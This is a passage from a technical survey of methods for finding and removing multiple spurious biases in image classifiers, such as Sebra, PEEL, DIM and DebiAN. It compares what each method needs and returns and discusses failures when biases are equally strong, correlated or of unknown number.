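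The car example suggests how such a method can help without separating the biases. If the three inputs serve as the embedding, misclassified images are about three times as far from their own cell when only the 25 images with two conflicts are misclassified as when all 500 images with a background conflict are. The rule would therefore choose the later moment, when only the 25 are misclassified. Giving those 25 images half the total weight makes each bias agree with the label in about 48% of the weighted data. Both biases lose nearly all their predictive value at once, and the user learns nothing about either.

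DebiAN's improvement did not carry over to UrbanCars. *Sebra*, citing figures from Li, Evtimov and colleagues, reports that the three gaps were 14.9, 10.5 and 69.0 points with DebiAN, almost the same as with standard training.

### What each method needs and returns

Of these methods, PEEL comes closest to recovering distinct, named biases because it tests each one separately, but it also requires the most from the user.

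| Method | What it uses besides class labels | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sebra | Assumption that harder images are less biased; bias labels for some settings | An ordered list of images, with no names |
| PEEL | Edits, and a judge of whether they preserve the label | A tested list of named biases |
| Removing singular directions | Nothing during training | Networks that use different features, shown on one artificial dataset |
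| DIM | CLIP, the training record, the number of subgroups | Several named directions, which may be weak subgroups instead of biases |
| FACTS | CLIP, held-out images, at most one bias per image | Several named clusters |
| DebiAN | Assumption that unequal accuracy within a class reflects bias | A less biased classifier on some datasets |
| Voronoi-cell method | Assumption that biases pull misclassified images far from their class | A less biased classifier |

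### Equally strong and correlated biases

Methods that rely on training order can't separate two biases that are equally strong. Sebra would give images with only a background conflict and images with only an object conflict the same rank. If the two biases are also equally common, DIM would fail too, because these two kinds of image would have the same average training record at every epoch. Every covariance would then involve both biases equally, so DIM could find only their sum. PEEL would still separate the biases because it edits them one at a time.

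Correlation between the biases causes a more gradual failure. Suppose that half of the images with a conflicting background also have a conflicting object. After the user rebalances the background, the next gradient is proportional to $(0.5,\,0,\,0.71)$ instead of $(0.5,\,0,\,1.35)$. The object is still the strongest signal, but only about half as strong as before. If the two biases always coincide, rebalancing one also removes the other.

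With the same half overlap, DIM's first direction from the early errors would have a cosine of 0.94 with the background axis and 0.33 with the object axis. The next direction can't fully correct this, because partial least squares always makes its directions perpendicular, and real bias directions may not be. Mertia and colleagues estimated a cosine of 0.58 between the two bias directions in UrbanCars, so no two perpendicular vectors can match both.

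Editing can break any correlation between visible features that the editor can change separately. It may be possible to change lipstick and heavy makeup separately, but the CelebA results show that faces are difficult to edit reliably.

### The number of biases and the core feature

Most of these methods don't determine how many biases there are. DIM returns as many directions as the user requests, and the similarity score doesn't help the user choose a number because it keeps rising as directions are added, from 9.9 with two to 29.9 with ten. Yunis's procedure stops only when it runs out of directions. PEEL has a stopping rule, but it only establishes that none of the proposed edits matters any more, so a bias that nobody proposed would remain.

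A method that keeps removing features will eventually remove the core feature too. In the car example, this could happen in the first round of Yunis's procedure. A linear classifier trained for long enough comes to rely almost entirely on the car, because no other feature is right on every image. Removing its strongest direction would then force the next classifier to use the background and the object. Rebalancing has the same weakness if the core feature is easier to learn than the biases.

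Among these methods, only PEEL explicitly guards against this, by checking its edits, and the check has to be strict. Worst-group accuracy on the composite bird photographs fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when Alavi corrected only for the background, leaving the watermark bias in place, and let 5% of the edits change the bird without changing the label.
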